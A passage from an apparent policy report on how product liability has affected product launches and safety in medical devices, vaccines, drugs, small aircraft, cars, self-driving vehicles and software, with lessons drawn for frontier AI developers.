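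| Other firms, category under litigation | −6 | Yes |
| Defendants, most closely related categories | −2 | No |
| Defendants, more distant categories in the same medical specialty | +5 | Yes |
| Defendants, other medical specialties | +1 | No |

The increase within the same specialty suggests that firms moved some staff and money away from the products being sued over. An orthopaedics company facing lawsuits over one type of hip implant might release more devices for other joints. If AI developers behaved similarly, lawsuits over companion chatbots would delay new companion chatbots while speeding up the release of coding tools.

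In the device data, the defendants' rivals also slowed down, although less than the defendants did. Their slowdown is harder to interpret. They may have worried that they would be sued next, or waited to learn what courts and regulators would expect of them. In the race models, a firm benefits when its rival is delayed and also feels less pressure to hurry.

This separation between product lines may be weaker in AI. A hip implant and a knee implant are separate devices, but a developer's chatbot and coding tool may run on the same model. If a lawsuit concerns how the model was trained, the developer can't easily shift its effort to an unaffected product.

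### Safer products after litigation

The devices that firms introduced later appear to have been safer. The share of problem reports that involved injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for new devices that firms applied to sell during litigation than for those they applied to sell beforehand. For devices from after the litigation, the share was 47 points lower. The number of reports also fell.

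These figures don't measure risk per patient, because Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device. A device can cause fewer injuries simply because doctors use it less or avoid it for their sickest patients. Patent data give some independent support, since firms devoted a larger share of their patents to safety during litigation, though the share returned to normal afterward.

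Total patenting didn't fall during litigation and may have risen, so the firms kept inventing while they slowed product launches. Patent data alone would not have shown that slowdown.

### Riegel v. Medtronic

In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients generally can't use state tort law to challenge aspects of a device that the FDA has reviewed through its strictest approval process, which requires evidence, including clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective. The ruling didn't protect devices cleared through an easier process, which only requires showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

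Litigation over the strictly reviewed devices then fell relative to other high-risk devices. Galasso and Luo found that litigation lowered the chance of a new application for a strictly reviewed device by about 12 percentage points before 2008, but they found no such decline afterward. They suggest that the remaining lawsuits were more often about manufacturing faults, which give a firm less reason to postpone a new design.

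The result after 2008 is uncertain because few lawsuits remained, and its margin of error is just wide enough to include the earlier 12-point fall. But the ruling is some evidence that preemption can keep lawsuits from slowing launches when a regulator has already examined the product. It is much weaker evidence about preemption for frontier AI models, which don't need a regulator's approval to launch in the United States.

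### Expected lawsuits and lawsuits under way

The threat of future lawsuits and the experience of being sued give a firm different incentives. Before anyone sues, a safer design reduces the damages the firm expects to pay. Once lawsuits over an old product have begun, a new design can't undo the injuries and may help the plaintiffs. Liability could therefore increase research at the manufacturers Viscusi and Moore studied and still reduce launches at the device firms being sued. Galasso and Luo add that lawsuits have to hurt defendants somewhat, or the threat of them would deter nobody.

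But the threat of lawsuits doesn't always encourage innovation. Most of the suppliers that abandoned implant makers did not yet face many lawsuits, and left because they had seen what happened to DuPont. A liable company's ability to reduce the danger also mattered. A device maker can redesign its product and charge more for a safer one, but a polymer supplier couldn't make a jaw implant safer and earned too little from the business to justify the risk. Finkelstein studied vaccines, another market in which sellers' liability was large compared with their profits. These cases fit Viscusi and Moore's finding that very high liability costs reduce innovation.

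Frontier developers are more like device makers for harms such as bad medical advice, because they can retrain a model and sell the safer version. They may be more like DuPont when the harm depends mainly on what a customer builds or what a criminal does, and liability would then be more likely to make them restrict access than improve the model.

### Delayed products and lost products

When a firm launches fewer products for several years, it may be postponing them or abandoning them. If it only postponed them, launches should later rise above their old level for a while as the firm catches up.

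Implant patents recovered after 1998 but didn't overshoot, so Galasso and Luo conclude that the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost rather than delayed.

The same test suggests that lawsuits also prevent some device launches. If a firm's annual chance of filing an application falls by 15 percentage points during a seven-year litigation, it files in about one fewer year than it otherwise would. To make up for this over the next seven years, its chance of filing would have to be 15 points above the old level. From the third year after litigation, the estimated chance was almost exactly the old level. The margin of error is about 16 points in either direction, so the firms may have caught up partly or even fully. A later device could also include improvements that the firm would otherwise have launched separately.

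Litigation had no clear effect on whether the firms left the product category. But the study covered only leading companies, so its data leave out start-ups that closed because of a lawsuit or never started because they feared one. It therefore can't show how many new products liability prevents by keeping small firms out.

Postponing an AI model for as long as the device makers postponed their products would usually amount to abandoning it. A hip implant can still be useful after seven years, but an AI developer would have replaced the model several times before the lawsuits ended.

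## Vaccines and medicines: what happened when liability changed

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Henry and colleagues put the average time from preclinical testing to approval at twelve years for drugs and three to seven years for medical devices. In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (2010), Philipson, Sun and Goldman report that companies seldom run more trials than the FDA demands. The FDA therefore largely decides when a drug goes on sale.

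Suppose the fear of lawsuits would by itself lead a company to test a drug for five years. Removing liability wouldn't change the launch date if the FDA requires eight years of testing, but could bring it forward by up to two years if the FDA requires only three. Philipson and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue for exempting FDA-regulated drugs from most product liability. They say liability mainly raises the price when the regulator already demands more safety than liability would produce.

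Frontier AI models don't need regulatory approval before release, as drugs do, so the history of drugs is weak evidence about how long a liable developer would test a model. It is better evidence about whether companies enter a risky market, stay in it, and supply a product they have already made.

### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In February 1976, government scientists identified a swine flu virus among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, where one soldier had died. They feared a pandemic, and on March 24 President Gerald Ford proposed vaccinating every American.

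Vaccine makers were already worried about lawsuits. *Vaccines and Product Liability*, a 1985 article, describes the *Reyes* ruling, which seemed to make manufacturers pay for any condition a jury blamed on a vaccine, whatever warning they had given. On January 5, 1976, before anyone had found the swine flu virus, an official at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) wrote in a memo that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business. The memo appears in the *Swine Flu Chronology January 1976–March 1977*, an appendix to Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair*.

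In April, Merck's insurer said it would exclude swine flu claims from July 1. By late June, none of the four manufacturers could get cover beyond that date. One of them, Merrell, refused to take part unless the government agreed to reimburse its losses from lawsuits.

Congress was unsympathetic at first, and one representative asked whether the insurers were trying to "blackmail the American people". According to *Legislation*, a chapter of the same book, the insurers tried in July to put together a policy but found nobody willing to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. The companies kept making vaccine, but only in bulk. About 100 million doses sat in vats, and it would take weeks to get them ready for doctors to use.

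In early August, an unknown disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. The CDC soon ruled out swine flu, but the scare had revived the stalled legislation, and Ford signed it on August 12. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-380* (1976) lists manufacturers' participation among its aims. Injured people now had to claim against the federal government, which could still recover money from a negligent manufacturer. Vaccination began that autumn.

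The dispute probably delayed the programme by weeks. Officials had asked for the first deliveries in July, so the companies might have started bottling as much as six weeks earlier. But other problems would have used up some of that time. Parke-Davis had made 2 million doses from the wrong virus, and officials thought this alone could delay vaccination by four to six weeks. Trials had not yet found a suitable dose for children and young adults. In June, the manufacturers offered only 80 million doses by October 1, half of what the government had wanted a month before that.

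Congress had sped up the vaccine's release by taking over the liability. No swine flu outbreak came, according to *The Swine Flu Program*, a report by the General Accounting Office, so nobody needed the vaccine that winter. But scientists linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing and sometimes fatal condition. Insurers had said they feared unforeseen side effects of this kind.

Continued liability might have kept the vaccine off the market, but it probably wouldn't have led the companies to find the problem. The field trials announced in April involved 3,000 volunteers. Later research estimated roughly one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated, so a trial of that size would have produced 0.03 additional cases on average.

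### Lawsuits over childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, many parents sued vaccine makers over DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). They blamed the pertussis component for convulsions and other neurological illness. Philipson and colleagues report that vaccine lawsuits between 1980 and 1986 sought a total of $3.6 billion.

The economist Richard Manning estimated the cost of these suits by comparing DTP with DT, a similar vaccine without the pertussis component. In 1975, a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents, in 2008 dollars. After 1982 the price of DTP rose, and by 1986 it cost $14.58 more than DT. By this estimate, liability made up almost 96% of the price of DTP.

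Higher prices didn't keep every manufacturer in the market. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) describes a large-scale exit by makers of childhood vaccines. In 1984 two of the three companies selling DTP in the United States stopped distributing it, and the CDC asked doctors to postpone booster doses so that infants could get their first ones. Low profits may also have encouraged companies to leave, since the government bought a large share of childhood vaccines and could bargain for low prices. Like the implant suppliers that Galasso and Luo studied, a large drug company could give up a small product that drew many lawsuits without much harm to the rest of its business.

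Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. From October 1988, a tax on each dose paid for a compensation fund. An injured patient had to apply to the fund before suing, but didn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. If certain injuries appeared within a set time, the fund presumed that the vaccine had caused them. Patients who accepted the decision gave up the right to sue the manufacturer. Those who rejected it could still sue, but not for failure to warn.

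By 1995, the price of DTP excluding the tax had fallen by 34%, while the price of DT had risen slightly. Philipson and colleagues got similar results with the tax included. They estimate that the lower price made the DTP market 11% more valuable to society, assuming that sales rise by 1.25% for every 1% fall in price. The 1.25% figure comes from ordinary drugs whose patents expired, and it seems too high for a vaccine that children need to attend school. Finkelstein thinks vaccination rates for these diseases were already about as high as they could usefully be. The larger benefit was probably that manufacturers kept supplying the vaccines.

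The sources disagree about whether injured patients received less from the fund than from lawsuits. Finkelstein writes that the fund's payments for successful claims were set well below the average from lawsuits. Philipson and colleagues calculate that the fund's average award was about $1 million, compared with about $420,000 per claim in the early 1980s, but they warn that the kinds of injury may have changed. The fund was much cheaper to run. Manning estimated that companies had spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for each dollar that reached a patient. The fund spent about 6 cents per dollar on lawyers' fees, excluding its own administrative costs.

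### Did liability relief bring new vaccines?

Finkelstein studied three federal policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 scheme, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, would pay for flu vaccination. Finkelstein reports a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases. Before the policies, each disease had about 0.5 new trials a year. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year beyond the trend for other diseases.

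The published estimate combines all three policies, and only the first concerned liability. Finkelstein's yearly counts allow a rough comparison for the liability change alone. The table shows these counts beside the original tax on each vaccine, which the government based on expected liability costs.

| Vaccine | Original tax per dose | New trials a year, 1983–86 | New trials a year, 1987–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
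| Pertussis | $4.56 (in DTP) | 0.50 | 2.85 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | $0.06 | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $4.44 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Polio | $0.29 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average of 26 unaffected diseases | – | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Across the four protected groups, the average number of trials a year rose by about 1.1, compared with 0.3 for the other diseases. Liability relief may therefore have added about 0.8 trials a year per group. Nearly all of the increase came from the first two rows, which overlap because a trial of a combined vaccine counts in both.

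Measles, mumps and rubella vaccines had also carried high liability costs, yet companies didn't test more of them. One explanation is that the existing pertussis vaccine left more room for improvement. Researchers were already developing a version with fewer side effects and might have tested it without any change in the law. But Finkelstein found no increase in trials before the policies, and pertussis trials rose from none in 1987 to five in 1988.

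Companies could respond this quickly because they already had promising vaccines that hadn't seemed worth the cost of human trials. Finkelstein found no clear effect on patents or preclinical trials. New approvals didn't increase until a policy had been in place for about seven years, when each affected disease had 0.3 to 0.4 more approvals a year. An AI developer that had held back a finished model for fear of lawsuits could release it much sooner after a change in the law.

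The rise in trials lasted throughout Finkelstein's data. A later drop would have suggested that companies had only brought planned trials forward, but there was none. Finkelstein concludes that the policies led companies to develop vaccines they otherwise would not have. But many of these vaccines added little for patients, because good vaccines already existed for three of the four groups that the 1986 scheme protected.

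### Bendectin and drug warnings

Lawsuits can also lead a company to withdraw an approved drug. In June 1983 Merrell Dow, successor to the company that had demanded indemnity for swine flu vaccine, stopped making Bendectin, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy. Families were suing the company because they believed the drug had caused birth defects. Henry and colleagues cite evidence that product liability led to the withdrawal.

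Bad publicity had probably hurt sales too, but the FDA hadn't ordered the company to withdraw the drug, and the same medicine stayed on sale in Canada. Later research found no link with birth defects. American women went thirty years without an approved version, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name in 2013.

Some drug withdrawals protect patients. Merck stopped selling the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 it agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement fund. Supporters of drug liability argue that the prospect of such payments makes companies disclose risks earlier and withdraw harmful drugs voluntarily. It is hard to tell how much that prospect, rather than the trial results, influenced Merck's decision to withdraw Vioxx.

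The Supreme Court preserved drug makers' liability for inadequate warnings in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The plaintiff had lost part of an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. Most drug suits allege inadequate warnings because courts generally don't let patients sue over a drug's design. In 2006 the FDA had taken the position that its approval of a drug's label protected the maker from such claims, but the court disagreed by six votes to three. The ruling left the approval process unchanged, so it probably affects warnings, prices and withdrawals more than launch dates.

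Liability may also favour old drugs over new ones. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* reports an experiment in which state judges chose which of two drugs a company should market. The old drug killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to 1 in 50,000. Among 3 million patients, the new drug would be expected to kill 20 people and the old one 30, yet 57% of the judges chose the old one. They explained that companies attract less blame for well-known dangers. Executives might choose differently, but they have to consider how a judge would see their decision.

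### COVID-19 vaccines

After the swine flu programme, the General Accounting Office advised Congress to settle its liability policy before the next one. Congress did so for public health emergencies in a 2005 law. In March 2020, the health secretary used that law to shield manufacturers from almost all injury lawsuits, with an exception for wilful misconduct. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine nine months later. Congress was also debating broader protection for businesses, and the Congressional Research Service (2020) cited the 1976 swine flu law as an example of a federal statute that affected state tort claims.

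The companies had this protection almost from the start, so nobody can observe how they would have behaved without it. The American government also paid for research and factories and ordered doses in advance, and regulators reviewed results unusually quickly. These measures could explain much of the speed.

Delay is easier to see in other countries' contract talks. Pfizer offered vaccine to Brazil in August 2020, but the government objected to terms that made it responsible for injury claims. The government signed a contract in March 2021, after the Brazilian Congress passed a law allowing it to accept that responsibility. President Jair Bolsonaro's scepticism about the vaccine probably contributed to the delay.

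Argentina passed a law in 2020 that let the government indemnify suppliers, but not for negligence, and Pfizer wouldn't sell on those terms. The government removed the negligence exception in July 2021 and announced a deal later that month. Doses were scarce worldwide, so an earlier contract might not have brought vaccine to Argentina much sooner. Still, regulators elsewhere had authorised Pfizer's vaccine, and the question of who would pay for injuries helped delay its release in both countries.

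### Safety after liability relief

Philipson and colleagues used reports of adverse events from 1990 to 2006 to check whether manufacturers of childhood vaccines became careless after the compensation scheme reduced their liability. Five vaccines introduced before the scheme averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses, and eight introduced afterwards averaged 9.3. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the scheme didn't make vaccines more dangerous.

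The data are too crude to settle the question. Anyone can report an event, and nobody checks whether the vaccine caused it. Philipson and colleagues also didn't know how many doses doctors had given, so they estimated doses from the number of children of the recommended age. They found 4.4 reports per 100,000 doses for DTP and 8.4 for the newer version that replaced it, which they describe as safer. Their estimate probably made DTP look safer than it was, because it kept counting children as DTP recipients after doctors had switched to the new vaccine.

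Even so, the case for the 1986 scheme is fairly strong. Childhood vaccines prevent so much illness that avoiding even a small shortage could outweigh a modest loss of safety, and the FDA still had to approve every new vaccine. Henry and colleagues recommend lifting liability under these conditions.

The original tax may also have preserved some of the incentive that lawsuits had given manufacturers to make vaccines safer, since a safer version could hope to get a lower rate. That prospect ended in 1998, when a flat tax of 75 cents for each disease covered by a dose replaced the separate rates.

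## Aircraft, cars and automated driving

A new aircraft design, like a new drug, needs federal approval before a company can sell it. But a small plane can fly for fifty years, and until 1994 its maker could face lawsuits over it throughout.

### The collapse of small-aircraft production

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. General aviation is all civil flying outside the commercial airlines, and most of its aircraft are small planes with piston engines. The industry's yearly spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986.

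Cessna, the largest maker of piston planes, stopped building them in 1986. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) quotes its chief executive calling unlimited exposure to litigation "the sole reason". Many of the industry's lawsuits seem to have had little to do with faulty planes. Beech, another large maker, reviewed 203 crashes and found that federal investigators had blamed none of them on design or manufacture. It still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

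Lawsuits weren't the only reason for the industry's decline. AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) reports that shipments fell from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to about 2,500 in 1985, before Cessna stopped production. GAO's experts also blamed recessions, the repeal of a tax credit, higher running costs and competition from thousands of used planes. Trial lawyers argued that Cessna and Beech simply preferred to build business jets, which were more profitable. Rodriguez replies that lawsuits hurt piston planes the most because the profits on them were thin.

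The manufacturers put their liability costs in 1987 at $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built. Much of this went on claims over planes already in service, which a company would still face even if it stopped building new ones. Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits during the eight years when it built no piston planes. Falling sales also pushed up the cost per plane. A company with $100 million of such claims a year pays $10,000 per new plane if it builds 10,000 planes, and $100,000 if it builds 1,000.

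Old claims could still discourage new models, because they used up development money and companies could see from them what each new plane might cost in later decades. *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment* (Peterman, 1994) reports that outside litigation costs for one company's engine line averaged 51% of its engineering spending between 1982 and 1992. Peterman, an aircraft engineer, also says that lawsuits slowed certification, because Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials became harder to persuade if they had been through a lawsuit that questioned one of their earlier approvals, but gives no figures for this.

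A shortage of new planes can cause accidents. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led more people to fly homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Nelson and Drews attribute a 90% fall in sales to liability costs, which probably gives too little weight to other causes, but their accident estimate doesn't depend on why the fleet aged.

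### Recovery after the 1994 law

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, or GARA, barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over accidents in small planes more than 18 years old. Each replacement part had its own 18-year period. People injured on the ground could still sue, and so could victims of a manufacturer that had misled the FAA. The act did not change a manufacturer's liability during a new plane's first 18 years.

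Production partly recovered, with shipments tripling to 2,816 by 2000. Shipments of piston planes, which lawsuits had affected most, rose nearly fourfold, while those of other types roughly doubled. Four months after the law passed, Cessna decided to build a new factory, which opened in July 1996. GAO's experts rated the law as the most important reason for the recovery in manufacturing, but also credited the strong economy and new schemes for sharing business jets.

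Sales never returned to their old volumes. Manufacturers shipped 1,782 piston airplanes in 2025, according to the trade association GAMA, compared with about 14,000 in 1978, and the 2025 figure includes foreign makers. After inflation, the average new piston plane cost 25% more in 1999 than in 1994, partly because manufacturers were fitting more advanced equipment.

New companies also entered the market. Cirrus and Lancair weren't production manufacturers in the early 1990s, according to Aviation Consumer's *The World According to GARA*. Cirrus sold a plane with a whole-aircraft parachute. Shay's *One Aircraft Category Dominates General Aviation Aircraft Deliveries* reports that Cirrus delivered 797 aircraft in 2025, more than any other manufacturer. Cirrus had no large fleet of old planes, so the law offered it little immediate relief, and it was fully liable for its new design at launch.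 The law therefore seems to have helped established makers restart production more than it sped up new designs.

AI developers usually retire a closed model within a few years, so they should accumulate fewer claims over old products than Cessna did. Open-weight developers can't withdraw their old models, so their position is closer to Cessna's.

### Accidents after liability ended

Critics of the law predicted that it would lead to more deaths. They cited Beech's V-tail Bonanza, whose tail sometimes broke in flight. Beech acknowledged the defect only after more than 25 years and two prominent court cases.

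Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to test what happened to safety. After 1994, a plane's owner lost the right to sue the manufacturer when the plane turned 18, though its design stayed the same. They compared accidents among planes older and younger than 18, before and after the law, and adjusted for each plane's age, model and year of construction.

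Accidents fell by 13.6% when liability ended, according to the published estimate cited in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok. The working-paper version, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), estimated a drop of 11%, from a yearly accident chance of 0.74% per plane to about 0.66%. It found almost the same drop among planes that turned 18 in the years after the law passed. When the analysis was repeated as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared.

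Helland and Tabarrok attribute the drop in accidents to owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer recover damages from the manufacturer. Night flying in the affected planes fell by about two-thirds, and pilots more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans. Some of the drop came from less flying, because the study measured accidents per plane rather than per hour in the air, and the share of planes in active use fell by about 5%.

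The study suggests that users of a dangerous product become more careful when nobody will compensate them. A business that runs an AI agent might respond the same way, but outsiders whom the agent might harm usually couldn't. The study doesn't show that exempting manufacturers from liability is safe, because they had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier.

### Did lawsuits make cars safer sooner?

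American carmakers certify for themselves that a new car model meets federal safety standards, and they don't need a regulator's approval before selling it. In this respect they are closer to AI developers than drug or aircraft makers are.

In *Product Liability and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1991), John Graham used case studies to examine why carmakers had adopted particular safety improvements. He found little evidence that the growth of liability had been necessary for these improvements. Regulation, consumer demand and engineers' professional standards would have been enough, but lawsuits seemed to have brought some improvements sooner.

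Graham also tested statistically whether liability reduced deaths in passenger cars and found no such effect. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, objects that Graham measured liability by counting published court decisions. If fear of a rule had led carmakers to settle every case, this measure would have shown no liability. The evidence for regulation is stronger. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) cite Graham and two other studies that credit federal standards with large reductions in deaths.

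Lawsuits and regulation often worked together. FindLaw's *Can Trial Lawyers Really Help Make Cars Safer?* credits litigation with helping to move fuel tanks to safer positions. It also credits the combination of lawsuits and a 1986 federal report for the switch from lap belts to three-point belts in rear seats. Trial lawyers stand to gain from such claims, but a more neutral review by Schwartz also concludes that product liability made manufacturers more willing to improve their designs, though less reliably than economic models assume.

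The engineer Castaing, in *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, argues that lawsuits slow improvements. If an engineer proposes better brakes, a plaintiff's lawyer can present the proposal as proof that the company knew its existing brakes were deficient. The medical device makers that Galasso and Luo studied also worried that a quick design change would look like an admission of fault. Castaing notes that Ford faced more than 1,000 product liability cases in the United States in 1992 and Ford of Europe faced one, although European carmakers led in safety. The comparison is weak, because Volvo and Mercedes also sold cars in America and could face lawsuits there.

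Juries have given carmakers some reason for this fear. In a case Viscusi describes, jurors awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a minivan door latch. Chrysler had calculated that a new latch would cost 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for retooling, and decided it wasn't worthwhile. An appeals court later overturned the punitive award. In an experiment, mock juries punished a company for weighing costs against lives even when it valued each life as highly as the federal safety agency did. A company that expects such treatment may launch on the same date but not write the calculation down.

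### The dispute over airbags

General Motors sold cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, but few customers bought them and the company stopped selling them. Carmakers then spent years opposing a federal requirement for automatic crash protection. They worried, among other things, about lawsuits over airbags that failed or went off by mistake. But people injured in cars without airbags also sued, arguing that leaving them out was a design defect. The report *Driven to Safety: How Litigation Spurred Auto Safety Innovations* (2010) includes airbags among its examples.

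Carmakers faced possible lawsuits whether they installed airbags or not, and the timing of airbag adoption fits regulation and demand better than the threat of either kind of lawsuit. Airbags spread after the government began phasing in automatic restraints with 1987 models and buyers started to want airbags. Congress then required them in all new cars from the 1998 model year. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a 1987 Honda without a driver's airbag, because federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

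The fear of lawsuits over airbag deployment had some basis. Early airbags killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, before manufacturers made them less forceful. But airbags also saved thousands of lives, so a long delay still did the public more harm than good.

### Who pays when the car drives itself

When a human driver causes a crash, the driver's insurer usually pays. If the car was driving itself, the victims have more reason to blame its manufacturer. Most automated systems on sale require the driver to watch the road. More advanced systems, known as Level 3, let drivers look away until the car signals them to take over, and a robotaxi needs no driver.

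Suppose human drivers cause an average of $500 of damage per car each year, and an automated system would cause $250. The manufacturer's liability rises from almost nothing to $250 a year, even though the roads are safer. This needn't delay the launch, because the owner no longer has to insure against $500 of damage. The manufacturer can charge $350 a year for the system and leave both better off.

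Juries may award more against a rich company than victims could collect from a driver with limited insurance. If payments per crash tripled, the manufacturer would expect to pay $750 a year, more than the owner saves. Liability would then be an obstacle to releasing the system, unless the system cut crashes by a larger factor than payments rose.

### Audi and Mercedes-Benz

In 2017 Audi presented a version of its A8 saloon with a Level 3 system for traffic jams. It never activated the system for customers, and it abandoned the plan in April 2020 because, it said, there was "no legal framework" for approving such a system in a production car. Germany had changed its traffic law in 2017 to let drivers look away from the road, but European carmakers also need technical approval for each type of vehicle, and no approval rules existed for Level 3. The United Nations body that writes those rules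 adopted the first set in June 2020.

Mercedes-Benz received German approval under these rules in December 2021 and began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in May 2022. Both carmakers faced the same German liability law, but the approval process had changed, which suggests that licensing held Audi back more than liability did. Liability may still have made Audi less eager to wait for the rules, especially as the A8 was already several years old.

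Mercedes told customers it would accept responsibility for crashes its Drive Pilot system caused while driving. It advertised the system as giving customers "what matters most: time", and drivers can't make much use of that time if they are legally at fault for not watching the road. But drivers still had to take over when the car alerted them, and the system initially worked only on German motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour. German law also requires car owners to carry insurance that pays victims first, so Mercedes was mainly promising to bear the cost of its own defects.

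Accepting responsibility helped Mercedes launch but didn't create a large market. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the company would leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because of weak demand and high costs.

### Cruise's withdrawal

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying Cruise's cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country, saying it needed "to rebuild public trust".

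The company reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so even the higher figure was about 0.1% of the investment. When General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The loss of permits and the cost of continuing explain the withdrawal much better than damages do. Damages could have mattered more, however, if there had been more victims and they had been less willing to settle.

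### The Tesla verdict and the growth of robotaxis

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury assigned the other 67% to the driver, who had looked down for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator. The driver had been using Autopilot, which requires constant supervision. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

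Tesla responded that the verdict "only works to set back automotive safety" and threatened the development of life-saving technology. Its own launches show little sign of a setback. Tesla had opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, six weeks before the verdict, with an employee in each car to monitor it. In January 2026 it began offering some rides there without a monitor in the car. Before the Austin service opened, Elon Musk had warned that the date might slip because Tesla was being "super paranoid about safety". Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to that caution, but the example of Cruise would have too.

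The verdict also weakens one argument for keeping a human in charge. Tesla told drivers they were responsible, but it still owed $243 million. If manufacturers face such awards even for supervised systems, they save less on liability by avoiding full automation.

Licensing explains more about where driverless cars run than tort liability does. In early 2026 Tesla was offering rides without a human driver in Texas but used human drivers for its ride service in California, where it lacked a driverless permit. It could face tort claims in both states.

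Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has no human driver to blame for its cars' mistakes, yet it grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 in February 2026. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles of driving and found 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have generated. At that rate, Waymo's total injury payments would be lower than human drivers' even if its average payment were twelve times as large. Better technology has made its liability affordable, but only after years of testing and billions of dollars of spending.

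### Accepting liability to win customers

A company can use liability to reassure buyers who can't judge its product's safety themselves. Geistfeld describes a 1980 argument by the economist Sanford Grossman that a full warranty can reveal how safe a product is. Suppose a safe driving system causes $200 of damage a year and an unsafe one $1,000, and buyers will pay $600 a year more for a system whose maker promises to cover the damage. The safe system's maker gains $400 a year by making the promise, while the unsafe system's maker would lose $400. Buyers can therefore take the promise as evidence of safety, and the maker of a safe system may be able to launch it before building a long public record.

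Regulators can require the same promise. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a self-driving car to be authorised only if a company accepts legal responsibility for it. This gives officials a company to hold to account, and the company doesn't have to persuade each customer that they won't be at fault.

A promise to accept liability doesn't ensure that a product reaches the market. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, but ten years later Volvo still had no such car on sale. Such a promise also means little if the company couldn't pay or underestimates the danger. Waymo can estimate its future claims from millions of miles of driving. After enough use, a frontier AI developer could make a similar promise about everyday errors, but it has no comparable record for estimating the cost of a catastrophe.

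## Software sold with little liability

Software makers have faced much less tort liability than the makers of cars, aircraft or medicines, and they have rarely needed a regulator's approval to launch a product. Many release products with known faults and repair them later. But they may do this more because repairs are cheap than because liability is weak, since a company can send a fix to millions of computers for almost nothing.

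### Why software makers seldom pay for defects

Software makers face little liability mainly because of the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from suing for negligence over purely financial losses, according to Musser (2025) in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*. Most software doesn't control anything physical, so its faults usually shut down computers, expose private data or delete files, and American law treats the resulting losses as financial. Courts have let claims go ahead when faulty code caused a physical injury, as when a heart monitor malfunctioned and burned a patient's heart.

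The economic loss rule varies between states. After a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court examined eleven states' versions and found that six didn't automatically bar the claims. Software licences also often disclaim warranties and tort liability, and courts routinely enforce these terms even when customers couldn't negotiate them. The terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, but the economic loss rule still applies to their claims.

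When software physically injures someone, it is unsettled whether the software counts as a product, as it is in AI cases. If it doesn't, the victim has to show that the developer was careless. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* notes that lawyers have struggled to do this because it is hard to say what careful software development involves. The essay links software's rapid innovation to its limited liability, and cites COVID-19 vaccines and rocket launches as other examples. But these are selected successes, and they don't show how quickly software would have developed under stricter law.

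Software companies can cause large losses without paying for them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and caused about $10 billion in losses. Musser reports that the company appears to have rushed the update out untested, and quotes two security experts who said it should have gone to 1% of users first, then 10%, then everyone. If losses rose in proportion to the number of users, stopping after the first 1% would have limited them to about $100 million. Most of the losses were financial, so tort law gave CrowdStrike little reason to release the update in stages.

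### Launching early and repairing later

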